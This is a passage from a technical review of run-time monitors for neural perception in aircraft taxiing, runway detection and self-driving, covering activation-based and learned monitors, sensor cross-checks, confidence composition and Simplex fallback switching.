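Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) compared three monitors for a network that finds the runway during a landing approach in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*. They trained the network on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 others. They counted a runway outline as wrong if its overlap with the true outline was less than 70% of the area the two covered together. The network made an error on 20.2% of the test images.

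One monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within the permitted range for an approach. Another compared simple image statistics, such as brightness and the number of edges, with those of the training images. The third fitted boxes to the activations of a layer next to the output for correct detections. The figures are percentages of all test images.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct outputs rejected |
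|---|---|---|---|
| Position and attitude | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 |
| Image statistics | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 |
| Activation boxes | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 |

The activation monitor was the most selective of the three, but it rejected only 20% of the wrong outputs, along with 8% of the correct ones. The position check rejected 23% of the wrong outputs and 20% of the correct ones, which is little better than rejecting images at random. Together, the three monitors caught 48% of the errors but also rejected 39% of the correct outputs. Dario and colleagues conclude that this makes the system unavailable too often for safety-critical use.

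Dario and colleagues then added artificial fog, blur, noise and brightness to the test images. With the heaviest noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of images, and the activation monitor caught only 6% of those errors, while the image-statistics monitor rejected every image. An activation monitor can therefore miss errors even on images that are plainly unlike the training data. They attribute this to the monitor's dependence on the network, since noise that disturbs the network also disturbs the activations the monitor reads.

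Novelty is a more useful warning sign when it causes the detector's errors. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) tested whether monitors could identify images in which a person detector had missed someone. On familiar kinds of photograph, three out-of-distribution monitors that used the person detector's internal features had AUROC scores of 0.525 to 0.543, close to guessing. On unusual material such as sketches, paintings and bad weather, two of the three did better, scoring 0.662 and 0.689.

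These tests measure how well monitors separate right outputs from wrong ones, but none measures violations of a perception contract. A runway outline that fails the 70% rule might still give a position accurate enough for the controller, and one that passes might not. The miss rate for errors that endanger the aircraft could therefore be higher or lower than the measured rate.

### Reading several layers

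A monitor that also reads an earlier layer can separate some scenes that produce the same values in a later one. Two images that match in an early layer will also match in every later layer that depends only on it, but images that match in a later layer may differ in an earlier one. The monitor still cannot separate two positions from which the camera takes the same picture.

A monitor that can distinguish two scenes may still be unable to identify which estimate is wrong. Li, Lu and colleagues found that many of a network's features are irrelevant to recognising a given kind of unfamiliar image. Keeping only the most relevant features raised the AUROC of a distance-based detector by more than 0.10 on average. But the best selection for one set of unfamiliar images made the detector worse on others, and designers do not know in advance which kind the system will encounter. Adding layers adds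 both relevant and irrelevant features.

No selection would have been enough for some images. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a simple classifier on labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which a real monitor does not have, and it still could not cleanly separate the two groups on the harder sets.

Adding layers can also have little effect. For TRIM, Yatbaz and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 0.694 from one middle layer, 0.704 after adding an earlier layer, and 0.692 after also adding one closer to the output.

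Features from a different network may help more. Yang and colleagues first pass each image through a general-purpose vision network, which keeps features that a specialised network discards because it was trained on more varied data. Used alone, it was excellent at rejecting images from a different domain, such as digits shown to a medical network, but poor at recognising new classes within the same domain. They therefore use it as a filter before a detector that reads the specialised network. This approach addresses foreign scenes but not ordinary mistakes on familiar ones.

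### Training on known failures

The simplest way to use known failures is to leave them out of the record of familiar activations, as the original activation-pattern method does. Guérin and colleagues measured the benefit for a box monitor. One of their networks misclassified only 127 of its 50,000 training images, but those images tended to be outliers that enlarged the boxes. Removing misclassified images takes little extra work, but it raised the average share of errors caught only slightly, from 75% to 77%. The share of alarms that were justified stayed at 68%.

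Designers can also train a second model to predict when the first will fail. The idea predates deep learning. Rahman, Corke and Dayoub (2021), in *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception*, trace it to programs that checked whether an algorithm had correctly located a person's limbs. *Unveiling AI's Blind Spots* (2024) applies it to modern classifiers, with a "mentor" model that predicts another model's errors on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

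The monitor that Zimmermann and colleagues propose combines this training with information from outside the detector. It converts the detector's internal features into a list of 64 numbers, does the same with the features of DINO, a general-purpose vision model, and computes the angle between the two lists. The team labels each training photograph according to whether the detector found every person in it, and trains the monitor to produce a small angle when the detector succeeded. A large angle raises an alarm. The angle between two random lists of this length is almost always large, so the monitor tends to raise an alarm on inputs that neither model handles in a familiar way.

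On familiar kinds of photograph, the monitor reached an AUROC of 0.929. With the threshold set for a false-alarm rate of 5%, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the photographs that the monitor accepted, compared with 64.3% in all photographs, but still missed about one person in six. With a monitor trained on the same failure labels but using only DINO's features, the detector found 69.1%, so the labels alone do not explain the improvement.

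The advantage shrank on unusual images, where the AUROC fell to 0.803. In bad weather, the share of people found rose only from 66.1% to 71.4%. On sketches, an out-of-distribution detector did better than the trained monitor. The system also runs two large vision models on every image, and Zimmermann and colleagues have not yet measured the resulting delay. They acknowledge that an attacker might deceive both models at once.

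Because DINO processes the image separately, this monitor can distinguish scenes that look the same in the detector's layers, and therefore look the same to a trained monitor that reads only those layers. TRIM, which relies on the detector's layers, raises alarms on 24% of scans without a missed object when it catches half the failures, on 50% when it catches 80%, and on more than 90% when it catches 99%.

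Comparing outputs over time can work much better when the failure has a recognisable form. The monitor in *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) tracks objects and can detect, for example, that a nearby pedestrian has vanished without leaving the area. In 100 simulated runs under difficult conditions, it caught 29 of 31 silent failures, and it raised no false alarms in normal runs. However, this check would miss a pedestrian whom the network never detected, because there would be no disappearance to flag.

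### Calibrating on measured errors

Designers can set the alarm threshold using measured errors instead of examples of unfamiliar images. This shows the trade-off between missed errors and false alarms, but it cannot make the monitor better at distinguishing correct outputs from incorrect ones. In the digit experiment, even the strictest setting missed 37 errors and raised 684 false alarms.

Measured errors can also support a statistical limit on the miss rate. If a monitor catches all n errors in an independent test sample, then with 95% confidence its true miss rate is at most

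1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

To show that the monitor misses at most 1% of errors, the designers need to test it on 299 errors and find no misses. A network that is wrong on 1.19% of images, like the digit classifier, would produce that many errors in about 25,000 labelled images.

For a control system, the relevant errors are breaches of the perception contract, and these often occur several in a row on the same vehicle. For example, the 410 breaches in the landing study by Li, Yang and colleagues came from only 30 landings, so they provide much less evidence than 410 independent breaches would.

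The limit also applies only to errors like those in the sample. In Dario and colleagues' tests, the same activation monitor caught 20% of the errors on ordinary images but 6% under heavy noise, so a miss rate measured in one set of conditions would have been wrong in the other. Retraining a monitor can also change its miss rate. Yatbaz and colleagues trained TRIM three times with different random starting points and kept the alarm threshold the same. The three versions caught 66% of the failures on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Designers would therefore need to calibrate each trained version separately, and again whenever they change the network it monitors.

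## Other run-time evidence of perception error, and how it is combined

A perception error can sometimes be detected even when the network's activations look normal. Another sensor's reading may conflict with the estimate, or the estimate may change faster than an aircraft can move. The weather alone may indicate that the network is likely to fail. Some of these signs can prove that the error assumption is violated, while others only indicate that a violation is more likely.

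### Checking the estimate against a second sensor

Suppose the taxiing aircraft has a second sensor that measures its offset to within 1 m, and the sensor reads 2 m. The true offset is then between 1 and 3 m. The perception contract allows estimates from 2p − 6 to 2p + 6 at offset p. A sound monitor, one that never approves an unsafe estimate, has to check this condition at every offset the aircraft might have. At an offset of 3 m, the estimate must be at least 0 m, and at 1 m, it must be at most 8 m, so the monitor can approve estimates from 0 to 8 m.

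The approved range shrinks as the second sensor becomes less accurate. For the same reading of 2 m:

| Accuracy of the second sensor | Possible true offsets | Estimates the monitor can approve |
|---|---|---|
| exact | 2 m | −2 to 10 m |
| within 1 m | 1 to 3 m | 0 to 8 m |
| within 2 m | 0 to 4 m | 2 to 6 m |
| within 3 m | −1 to 5 m | 4 m only |

A monitor that enforced the uniform 1 m error bound would approve far fewer estimates using the same sensor. With a sensor accurate to 1 m, the monitor could approve only an estimate of exactly 2 m, because no other value is within 1 m of every offset from 1 to 3 m.

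Even with the contract, the monitor raises some false alarms near the edge of the band. If the second sensor reads 4 m, the aircraft is between 3 and 5 m from the centreline and the approved estimates run from 4 to 12 m. If the aircraft is at 3 m and the network correctly reports 3 m, the monitor still raises an alarm, because the same estimate would be unsafe if the aircraft were at 5 m. The calculation assumes that the second sensor stays within its stated accuracy.

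### Disagreement between modules

A self-driving car usually has several modules that detect the same obstacles with different sensors, and there may be no accuracy guarantee for any of them. If two modules report positions for the same obstacle that are d metres apart, at least one is wrong by d/2 metres or more. Even if they agree, both may be wrong in the same way.

A disagreement between modules does not show which one is at fault. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2020) applies a 1960s theory about computer processors that test one another to this problem. In one example, five modules form a ring and each checks the next. If exactly one module is faulty, the pattern of passed and failed checks identifies it. If two are faulty, two different pairs can produce the same pattern, partly because a faulty module's own checks are unreliable.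 To identify up to t faulty modules, a system needs at least 2t + 1 modules, and at least t others must check each one.

Majority votes have a similar limit. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a vote among perception models that use different sensors. The vote covers only obstacles in a safety zone around the vehicle. A vote among three models can correct a mistake made by one of them, but not the same mistake made by two.

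Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, applied fault diagnosis to Apollo, the self-driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. Their 18 tests compared the obstacles found by the camera, the radar, the lidar (a laser scanner) and the module that fuses the three. A test failed if two outputs differed in the number of obstacles, in the type of a matched obstacle, or by at least 2.5 m in its position. The number of simultaneous failures that these tests are guaranteed to identify depends on how reliable each test is:

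- five, if a test fails whenever anything it checks has failed;
- three, if a test may also pass when everything it checks has failed;
- none, if a test may pass when anything it checks has failed.

The last kind is the easiest to build. In ten simulated driving scenarios, the simplest rule, which raises an alarm when any test fails, correctly determined whether a fault was present in 89% of test samples. A probabilistic method identified the specific fault more accurately but correctly determined whether one was present in only 77% of samples, because it sometimes treated a failed test as a false alarm. A monitor used only to trigger a handover of control may therefore work better with the simple rule.

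In another simulation, a deer crossed the road. The radar detected it but the camera did not, and the monitor raised an alarm. As the car came closer, the deer left the radar's field of view and entered the lidar's. For a few metres, the camera and the lidar both missed the deer, so their outputs agreed and the test comparing them passed.

### Implausible changes over time

An aircraft can move only a limited distance between two images, which limits how much successive estimates can differ. In the taxiing example, the controller steers back by half the reported offset, so the next estimate should be about half the current one. A gust can shift it by up to 2 m, and the errors in the two estimates can each shift it by up to 1 m, for a total of 4 m. After an estimate of 2 m, the next should be within 4 m of 1 m, which is between −3 and 5 m. An estimate of 6 m would prove that at least one premise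 of the safety proof is false, but that premise might be the limit on gusts rather than the limit on the network's error.

This check responds to changes in the perception error, so it cannot detect a constant one. If the network always reports 3 m too little, the errors in successive estimates cancel, and the estimates change just as they would with perfect perception. The aircraft settles around a line 3 m to the right of the centreline, and gusts can push it up to 7 m out.

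A gust can also hide a sudden error. If the previous estimate was exact, the check is certain to detect only new errors larger than 6 m, because a 2 m gust in the opposite direction can mask part of the error.

Checking whether each estimate falls within a plausible range would be weaker still. In one case study by Păsăreanu and colleagues, TaxiNet's outputs always lie in the safe range even though the aircraft can leave it, so a range check there would never raise an alarm.

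For Apollo, Antonante and colleagues added tests that compare detections at successive moments, after allowing for each obstacle's expected movement. Among the methods for identifying faulty outputs, the highest precision (the share of reported faults that were real) rose from about 90% without these tests to 97% with them.

### Learned monitors of operating conditions

A monitor can also learn the conditions in which a network tends to fail. It then needs neither the network's activations nor a second measurement of position. Torfah, Junges and colleagues built such monitors for TaxiNet in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy* (2021). They excluded the camera images and the network's output from the monitor's inputs because these could be unreliable in the situations the monitor was meant to recognise.

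The team ran 500 simulations with varied weather, times of day and starting positions. The aircraft had to come within 2.5 m of the centreline in 10 seconds and stay there. They labelled each moment by whether the aircraft would mostly meet this requirement over a ten-step period starting five steps later, which leaves the system time to react to an alarm. An algorithm then learned a decision tree from the labelled data to predict whether the aircraft is about to stray. The team weighted missed dangers more heavily than false alarms during training.

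The first tree used only the weather, the time of day and the starting position. It raised alarms mainly on clear afternoons, when the aircraft's own shadow caused perception errors. With this monitor, the aircraft still left the runway in many simulations, near the markers 1,000 feet along it. Long black skid marks, which were not among the tree's inputs, covered the centreline there. After the team added skid marks as an input, a new tree raised an alarm once the aircraft had driven over them for ten time steps.

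In their earlier simulations, Fremont and colleagues removed a tyre mark from the scene after experiments suggested that it had almost no effect on TaxiNet. The effect of one mark evidently did not predict the effect of a long stretch of them. Testing only one version of a condition can therefore lead designers to leave that condition out of the monitor.

The decision tree predicts whether the aircraft will stray from the centreline, not whether the perception error exceeds 1 m. This prediction is more closely related to safety, but it provides no bound on the error for use in the proof. Torfah and colleagues don't aim for a monitor that never misses a danger because, they argue, such monitors raise so many alarms that people start to ignore them.

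Other studies link perception errors to conditions that a vehicle can measure. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) reports that TaxiNet makes different kinds of mistakes, at different rates, in bright and dark images. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2023) combines a statistical analysis of a similar taxiing network with run-time monitoring. For cars, *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) learns a monitor in fuzzy logic, where a condition can be partly true. It relies on a separate monitor to detect when the car has left the conditions it was designed for.

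### Inferring the possible true states

The inverse of a perception contract, called its preimage, maps an estimate to the set of true states that could have produced it. If the network conforms to the contract, the true state is in that set. Miao and colleagues use the preimage to correct the controller's input, so that the controller acts on the riskiest state in the set instead of the estimate.

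Suppose a car's network estimates that the vehicle ahead is 20 m away, with an error of up to 5 m. The true distance is then between 15 and 25 m. The controller brakes as if it were 15 m, because braking that is hard enough at that distance is also hard enough at any longer one.

This reasoning underlies their safety theorem, which has three main conditions:

1. The controller must be safe with perfect perception.
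2. The network must conform to the contract, so that the set of possible states always contains the true one.
3. Any command that keeps a riskier state inside the invariant must also keep every less risky state inside it.

The first condition ensures that the controller's command is safe for the riskiest state in the set. The true state is in the set and is no riskier, so the command is safe for it too.

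The proof doesn't need the contract's correctness condition. If that condition also held, the controller could safely act on the original estimate without correction. The method is therefore useful when a network's errors are too large for the controller but have a known limit.

The third condition suits braking better than steering. Suppose that in fog the taxiing network can be wrong by 3 m either way, and it reports that the aircraft is 2 m right of the centreline. The aircraft is then somewhere between 1 m left and 5 m right. The riskiest position is 5 m right, where the controller steers 2.5 m left. But if the aircraft is really 1 m left, this command and a 2 m gust take it to 5.5 m left, outside the band. The only safe choice is to steer left by exactly 2 m, as the controller would if the network had reported 4 m.

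*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) avoids this problem by allowing an action only if it is safe in every state that the perception network leaves possible. Conformal prediction selects these states so that they include the true state with a chosen probability. In the paper's taxiing study, they are drawn from 15 states, which combine five ranges of the aircraft's offset with three ranges of its heading.

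### The cruise-control and quadcopter studies

Miao and colleagues tested their method on a simulated car that had to stay in its lane and keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. One network detected the vehicle and another detected the lane. They combined three road shapes, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers into 54 scenarios. The car was safe in all of them with perfect perception. When it used the networks, it was safe in the nine scenarios with clear weather, but in the other 45, which had varying amounts of fog and rain, it hit the vehicle ahead or left its lane.

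The team learned the preimage from about 5,000 pairs of estimates and true states. They used a Bayesian neural network, whose weights are random variables instead of fixed numbers. Repeated queries with the same estimate therefore give different outputs, which together form the set of possible states. The riskiest state was the one closest to a collision, a lane departure or a large heading error, and the team chose how much each risk counted by trial and error.

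The correction made 33 of the 45 unsafe scenarios safe, or 73%, and the nine safe ones stayed safe. Scenarios with the correction took 2.8% longer on average than with perfect perception. (A comparison with the uncorrected system would have meant little, since most of those runs ended in failure.)

Miao and colleagues examined the logs of the 12 remaining failures and found that the true state had been outside the learned set, which violated the theorem's conformance condition. On test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time, so some of the successful runs probably violated the condition as well.

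The controller also seems to affect how often a breach of conformance leads to an accident. Nine of the 12 failures occurred with one steering controller and three with another. With the third controller, the correction worked in all 15 unsafe scenarios.

An earlier study, *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, tested a related idea on a real quadcopter that had to find and land on a pad. For perception, the quadcopter used a conventional program that located a printed marker in the camera image. Most of the error arose because the camera and the system that tracked the quadcopter were not synchronised. A small neural network learned to convert each estimate, together with the quadcopter's state, into an ellipsoid that should contain the pad's true position. Training penalised ellipsoids that missed the pad or were larger than necessary.

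The quadcopter landed only if the ellipsoid fitted inside a box 10 cm wide, 10 cm long and 5 cm high. Otherwise it flew to the near edge of the ellipsoid and measured again. It landed safely in all ten trials, whereas a version that relied on its first estimate failed in nine. Computing an ellipsoid took about 3 milliseconds on the quadcopter's small onboard computer.

In flights with the same camera settings as in training, the ellipsoid did not contain the pad's true position in 0.19% of measurements. As the team increased the camera's delay, this rate rose to 0.93%, 2.05%, 4.07% and finally 11.05%. The ellipsoids had been learned for one delay and were too small for the errors at longer delays.

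### Combining confidence in several assumptions

A safety proof usually has several premises, and a different monitor may be suitable for each. Ruchkin and colleagues propose confidence composition, a three-step framework that combines the monitors' outputs into one estimate of the probability that the proof applies.

1. The designers verify the system and write its assumptions as a logical formula that is sufficient for safety. For the taxiing aircraft, the formula might be "the perception error is within 1 m AND gusts are within 2 m". With two redundant sensors, it might include "sensor A is accurate OR sensor B is accurate".
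2. They build a monitor for each assumption. It outputs a confidence between 0 and 1, which they calibrate with labelled data so that an assumption with a confidence of 0.8 holds about 80% of the time.
3. They combine the confidences with a rule that follows from the formula.

For two assumptions joined by AND, the simplest rule is to multiply the monitors' confidences. If they report 0.9 for the assumption about perception error and 0.8 for the one about gusts, the combined confidence is 0.72. A more cautious rule squares this, giving 0.52. A weighted average can be badly overconfident. If the monitors report 0.9 and 0.1, an equally weighted average is 0.5, although the probability that both assumptions hold can't exceed 0.1.

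For two assumptions joined by OR, the rule adds the confidences and subtracts their product. If two sensors are accurate with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, at least one is accurate with a probability of 0.98.

These rules treat violations as independent, which matters most for redundant sensors. If fog disables both sensors and the better one never fails otherwise, the probability that both are wrong is 0.1, rather than the 0.02 calculated by assuming independence. For assumptions joined by AND, a shared cause makes the calculated probability too cautious. If the perception error exceeds its bound only in storms that also break the gust limit, both assumptions hold with a probability of 0.8, rather than the product of 0.72.

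### Measuring and bounding the combined error

Ruchkin and colleagues measure how far a monitor's confidence is from the truth in two main ways.

- *Expected calibration error* is the average gap between the reported confidence and the actual probability that the assumption holds, in either direction.
- *Conservative calibration error* is the largest amount by which the reported confidence exceeds the actual probability.

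Suppose a monitor reports 0.9 half the time, when the assumption holds with probability 0.8. The other half of the time it reports 0.5, when the actual probability is 0.7. The two gaps are 0.1 and 0.2, so the expected calibration error is 0.15. The conservative calibration error is 0.1, because only the first gap is overconfidence.

The team proved a limit on the expected calibration error of the product of two monitors. Let a and b be the largest calibration errors of the two monitors at any confidence level, and V₁ and V₂ the variances of their outputs. The combined error is at most the larger of

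4ab and √(V₁V₂) + a + b + ab

With a = b = 0.05 and variances of 0.04, the limit is 0.1425. The proof requires three conditions besides the known calibration errors:

- The two assumptions are independent once the combined confidence is known.
- The combined confidence reveals nothing about an assumption that its own monitor doesn't already reveal.
- Knowing the combined confidence does not increase the variance of either monitor's output.

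In their case studies, Ruchkin and colleagues found that the first condition was approximately true and the third always held. They acknowledge that the third is difficult to prove.

The limit on overconfidence is weaker. With the same monitors, the conservative calibration error of the product can be as high as 0.30. A combined confidence of 0.55 would then guarantee only a 0.25 probability that both assumptions hold. Even for two perfectly calibrated monitors, the theorem allows an overconfidence of 0.25.

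A further theorem shows that if the assumptions are sufficient for safety, the combined monitor is no more overconfident about safety than about the assumptions. Limiting the expected calibration error also requires that most runs that break the assumptions or depart from the model end in failure, because otherwise the monitor would keep predicting accidents that don't happen.

### Results for a car and an underwater vehicle

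The first case study used Mountain Car, with a limit of 110 steps for the climb. One monitor estimated whether the starting position and sensor noise were within the verified range. The other checked whether the last six observations fitted the verified model, which assumed the gentler of two possible slopes.

In the second, a simulated underwater vehicle followed a pipeline and had to stay 10 to 50 m from it for the next 30 seconds. One monitor estimated whether the vehicle's position and heading were within the verified range, and the other again checked the model. In a third of runs, on average, a fin jammed and limited the vehicle's turns.

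The table shows how well each monitor predicted safety. For AUROC, higher is better, and for the calibration errors, lower is better.

| System | Monitor | AUROC | Expected calibration error | Conservative calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | starting state and noise | 0.699 | 0.285 | 0.456 |
| Mountain Car | fit to model | 0.674 | 0.241 | 0.436 |
| Mountain Car | product | 0.784 | 0.129 | 0.180 |
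| Underwater vehicle | position and heading | 0.796 | 0.111 | 0.316 |
| Underwater vehicle | fit to model | 0.659 | 0.239 | 0.317 |
| Underwater vehicle | product | 0.821 | 0.107 | 0.184 |

The product was better than either monitor alone on every measure. For the underwater vehicle, however, its advantage over the position monitor was small on all measures except overconfidence. When the designers had data from both monitors at the same moments, they could also learn combination rules. The best learned rule raised the AUROC for the underwater vehicle to 0.917.

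The team then recalibrated the monitors to penalise overconfidence more heavily. For the underwater vehicle, this removed the product's overconfidence but almost tripled its expected calibration error, to 0.310. For Mountain Car, the overconfidence hardly changed, because the model monitor became even less conservative in its predictions above 90% confidence. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using such monitors for early warning rather than as the final check on safety. Neither system used a camera, so the results don't show how well the method would work with a monitor for neural perception.

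*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) builds similar monitors into an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is safe. Some monitors check design-time assumptions, while others keep a numerical confidence score for each goal in the argument. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) sets out a research agenda in which verification would produce both proofs and run-time monitors, including monitors for contract assumptions and uncertainty bounds. The robotaxi company Zoox has introduced a "robot monitor" that assesses the health of the whole vehicle across hardware and software, according to *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (2026).

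## Switching to a fallback controller when the monitor raises an alarm

An alarm makes an aircraft safer only if the system can respond safely. In the Simplex architecture, small decision logic switches between the high-performance controller and a simpler fallback, and engineers have to verify both the logic and the fallback.

### From factory upgrades to neural networks

Simplex began as a way to change control software while the machinery was running. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, describe factories that kept outdated control programs because a faulty upgrade could stop production. The standard protection was to run identical copies of a program and take a majority vote on their outputs, but this made upgrades no easier. If engineers upgraded a minority of the copies, the improvement had no effect,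 and if they upgraded the majority, any bug in the new version could determine the output.

Sha and colleagues let the copies differ instead. A new program could control the plant as long as its behaviour satisfied a set of safety rules, and a trusted program took over if the rules were violated. In their demonstration, audience members could insert any bug into the program that balanced an inverted pendulum without making the balancing worse.

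In 1999 Danbing Seto and Lui Sha published an engineering method for finding the region in which the trusted controller can be relied on. A case study the following year described the design of such a controller for landing an F-16 fighter automatically. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation from Sha's university, describes Simplex more generally as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

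The high-performance controller can therefore be a neural network that nobody knows how to verify. A team including Sha has since applied the idea to perception. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) aims for verifiable collision avoidance in self-driving cars whose obstacle detection is faulty.

### The recoverable set

The decision logic has to switch while the fallback controller can still keep the system safe. The states from which the fallback can do this form the recoverable set. *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates* (Yang, Islam and colleagues) describes identifying this set as a key step in choosing when to switch. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) requires the state to be in an invariant set of the fallback when the switch happens, so that the fallback can keep it there.

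Suppose the pavement in the taxiing example ends 12 m either side of the centreline, and the fallback controller brakes to a halt within one step without steering. A gust can push the aircraft 2 m sideways while it stops, so the recoverable set extends 10 m either side of the centreline.

If the logic knew the true offset p, it could allow a steering command only when p − 0.5y lies between −8 and 8, so that even the worst gust would leave the aircraft within 10 m. At 5 m to the right, the logic would allow the command that follows from an estimate of −6 m, even though that estimate is 11 m wrong, because the aircraft could end up no further out than 10 m. At 10 m, it would reject the same command. This rule only stops perception errors from taking the aircraft somewhere the fallback cannot handle, and does not try to detect the errors themselves.

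In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) built this kind of trigger for a rotating inverted pendulum balanced by a small neural network. They approximated the recoverable set by an ellipsoid and used the measured angles and speeds to compute an index that is 0 when the pendulum is perfectly balanced and 1 at the ellipsoid's surface. The fallback takes over when the index reaches 1.

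Strictly, the logic should check the predicted next state, because one bad command can carry the pendulum out of the recoverable set before the next check. Nesti and colleagues left this prediction out. Processing time was short, the ellipsoid lay well inside the true recoverable set, and the problem never occurred in their experiments. They also sampled the ellipsoid's boundary while varying the model's parameters by 5%, and the fallback recovered the pendulum from every sampled state. They acknowledge that sampling cannot give an absolute guarantee.

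### Computing recoverable sets at run time

Overestimating the recoverable set is dangerous, while underestimating it makes the fallback take over needlessly. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) reduce needless takeovers for a wheeled delivery robot that has to stay within 1 m of its path.

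Whether the robot can recover from a given offset and heading depends on how sharply the path bends. The recoverable set, which contains the offsets and headings from which the robot can recover, is therefore small if it must be valid for every possible bend. Jäger and colleagues divide the range of curvatures into narrow bins and compute a recoverable set for each bin before deployment, which takes about 100 minutes per fallback controller. In operation, the decision logic estimates the curvature of the path ahead and intersects only the sets that the robot may need during its recovery.

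The robot also has two fallbacks. One drives at up to 1 m/s and can recover from more states, while the other drives at up to 1.5 m/s and usually recovers sooner. The logic allows a command if either fallback could recover from the resulting state. Each decision took 0.028 ms on average and 4.13 ms at worst, in a 50 ms control period.

In simulations that used the same equations as the proof, checking one step ahead was enough. The team reversed the robot's steering for three seconds in each of 4,000 runs, and it never strayed more than 0.982 m from the path. On the real robot, the same one-step check failed badly:

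| Steps predicted | Time ahead | Largest deviation on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 s | 11.44 m |
| 5 | 0.25 s | 2.31 m |
| 10 | 0.5 s | 1.11 m |
| 15 | 0.75 s | 0.68 m |

The equations left out effects such as wheel slip and the delay before the motors respond. Jäger and colleagues compensated by looking further ahead, by a distance they chose by experiment, so the margin that made the recoverable sets work on real hardware was not proven, although the sets themselves were. In a final test on an urban track, a neural network that imitated a human driver controlled the robot, with a prediction of 12 steps. The robot stayed within 0.42 m of its path, and the fallbacks took over about once per run, for roughly a second at most.

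Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) show that run-time checks can replace verifying the fallback in advance, so designers can use fallbacks that work well but are hard to verify. According to Jäger and colleagues, such designs are more permissive than fixed sets, but the check may not finish in time on a small onboard computer.

### When the state itself is in doubt

All of these triggers depend on a trustworthy measurement of the state. Sha and colleagues assume that the plant's state is observable, and Wang and colleagues assume that no sensor fails. On the taxiing aircraft, however, the state measurement may be wrong.

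Checking the network's estimate against the recoverable set would not help. Suppose the aircraft is 10 m to the right and the network reports 6 m to the left. Logic that used this estimate would predict a next offset between 5 m and 1 m to the left and approve the command. But the command steers the aircraft 3 m further right, and with a gust it ends up at 15 m, off the pavement.

A perception trigger therefore switches to the fallback controller when there is evidence that the estimate is wrong, such as an unfamiliar activation pattern or a conflict with another sensor. A design by Wang and colleagues is a partial precedent. Besides using the usual boundary trigger, it switches when the system's motion differs from its model's prediction by more than a threshold, for example because a damaged wheel has increased friction. But it calculates this difference from the measured state, so it still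 needs reliable sensors.

The boundary trigger fires on a small error near the edge but not on a large one on the centreline. A perception trigger cannot reliably distinguish these situations, so its designers have to work out in advance how far the aircraft could travel before an alarm takes effect, and ensure that the fallback can recover from there.

### How soon the alarm must act

This calculation requires a limit on how far one bad estimate can move the aircraft. An estimate of −40 m would make the controller steer 20 m to the right in a single step, and no fallback could make up for that. We therefore assume that the system clips the network's output to 6 m in either direction. While the aircraft is inside its 5 m band, an estimate within the 1 m error bound cannot exceed 6 m, so clipping never alters it.

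A bad estimate can now steer the aircraft at most 3 m the wrong way, and a gust can add 2 m. The worst case unfolds as follows:

1. The aircraft is 5 m to the right, at the edge of its band. The network reports −6 m and the monitor stays silent. The aircraft moves to 10 m.
2. The network reports −6 m again. If the alarm takes effect before the controller acts, the fallback takes over at 10 m. If it does not, the aircraft moves to 15 m, which is 3 m beyond the edge of the pavement.

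The system can tolerate one undetected bad step from inside the band, but not two. The alarm therefore has to act within one step of the first error's effect, and the fallback has to be safe from 10 m. A fallback that brakes within one step barely meets this requirement, because the last gust can carry the aircraft to exactly 12 m.

Slower brakes leave less time for detection:

| Steps needed to stop | Recoverable offset | Bad steps the system can absorb before the alarm |
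|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 m | 1 |
| 2 | 8 m | 0 |
| 3 | 6 m | 0 |
| 4 | 4 m | unsafe even with an immediate alarm |

In the last case, an aircraft at the edge of its band is already outside the recoverable set, so the fallback would be inadequate even with a perfect monitor.

The time allowed has to cover everything from capturing the camera image to applying the brakes, including the monitor's computation and the switch itself. In the original Simplex design, a group of three computers replaces a faulty controller within twice the longest sampling period after a violation becomes detectable. If that period were as long as a step in the taxiing example, the replacement could come too late. Some monitors gain time by predicting trouble before it begins. Torfah and colleagues trained theirs to do so five steps ahead.

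### What the fallback has to sense

A fallback that used the network's estimate would be affected by the same error that triggered the alarm. Braking in a straight line avoids this problem because it can be done without knowing the aircraft's offset.

A fallback controller that keeps the aircraft taxiing needs another position sensor, but a less accurate one may be enough. The steering rule can keep the aircraft within a distance of the centreline equal to the largest sensor error plus 4 m. A sensor accurate to 8 m would therefore keep it within 12 m, whereas the main controller needs an accuracy of 1 m to stay within 5 m. The arrangement is worthwhile because the fallback can use a less accurate sensor. If it needed one as accurate as the network is supposed to be, the aircraft could use that sensor all the time.

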